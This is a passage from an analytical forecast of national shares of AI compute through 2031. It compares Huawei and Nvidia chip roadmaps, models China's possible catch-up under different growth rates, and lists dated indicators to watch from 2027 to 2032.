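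Slower growth would also make national shares harder to change. Suppose a country has 15% of the world's stock and receives 25% of new supply. Its share rises to more than 20% in a year when the world's stock grows 2.2-fold, but to only 17% in a year when the stock grows 1.25-fold. A European programme that delivered its chips in 2027 would therefore raise Europe's share much more than one that received the same proportion of new supply in 2031. Europe 2031 also describes an ambitious policy that would give Europe a 15% share by 2031, with about nine of those percentage points coming from the United States, but most of the extra data centres would open only in 2030 and 2031.

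### Catching up after 2030

Hopes of a faster Chinese catch-up after 2030 depend largely on Huawei's plans for stacked logic and on Chinese lithography. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

If Huawei followed its published roadmap and Nvidia kept improving as fast as it did between the B200 and Rubin, Huawei's best chip would stay about as far behind Nvidia's as it is now. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Huawei's 8-bit speed should rise from 1 thousand trillion operations a second for the Ascend 950 in 2026 to 7.2 thousand trillion for the Ascend 980 in 2029. That is a 1.9-fold increase each year, about the same as Nvidia's rate.

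China could catch up much faster if American growth slowed and its own did not. On the converted shares, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China in 2031. If the American total then grew 1.25-fold a year and the Chinese total 2.2-fold, the rate at which Chinese companies' holdings grew in 2024 and 2025, China would catch up in about four years. If the Chinese total grew 1.5-fold a year instead, it would take about 13 years. The limit on EUV machines would slow TSMC's customers but not SMIC, which has no EUV machines. For China to keep growing quickly, its own bottlenecks in memory and older lithography machines would also have to ease.

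### Signs to watch

The events below would shift a forecast of national shares, in rough order of date.

- **Early 2027:** The EIA's count of new American capacity in 2026 will show how much of the planned 86 gigawatts developers finished. A large shortfall would make a slower American build-out, and so convergence, more likely.
- **17 February 2027:** Foreign data centres that already serve large Chinese customers need American licences from this date. Generous approvals would help China keep the chips it rents, and refusals would widen the gap.
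- **During 2027:** Chinese AI spending above Rhodium Group's $193 billion, with American spending below $1.16 trillion, would raise China's total above 17% of America's. JPMorgan expects large AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds, up from $368 billion this year, and a failure to find buyers would slow American companies most.
- **During 2027:** Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Deliveries matter more than orders here, because Chinese factories are already struggling to meet demand.
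- **End of 2027:** Epoch AI's model has CXMT using 55,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory, up from 30,000 a year earlier. Faster expansion with better yields would be among the strongest evidence for convergence.
- **December 2027:** Huawei's site at Wuhu should reach about 151,000 H100e, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Finishing on time would show that Huawei can fill large sites, though Colossus 2 already has seven times as much.
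- **2028:** Huawei plans to ship the Ascend 970 late in the year, and Nvidia plans to ship Feynman. A Huawei delay would point away from convergence and a Nvidia delay towards it. Europe should also reach its 8% peak, if companies build the sites they have announced.
- **2030:** Huawei's first Ascend with stacked logic is due. A Chinese EUV machine in commercial use by this date would be earlier than Epoch AI expects and would undermine most of the forecasts above.
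- **2032:** Alibaba Cloud aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, ten times its present capacity, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026). Europe 2031's forecast gives all of China about 56 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, so reaching the target mostly with AI chips would suggest that the forecast was too low.
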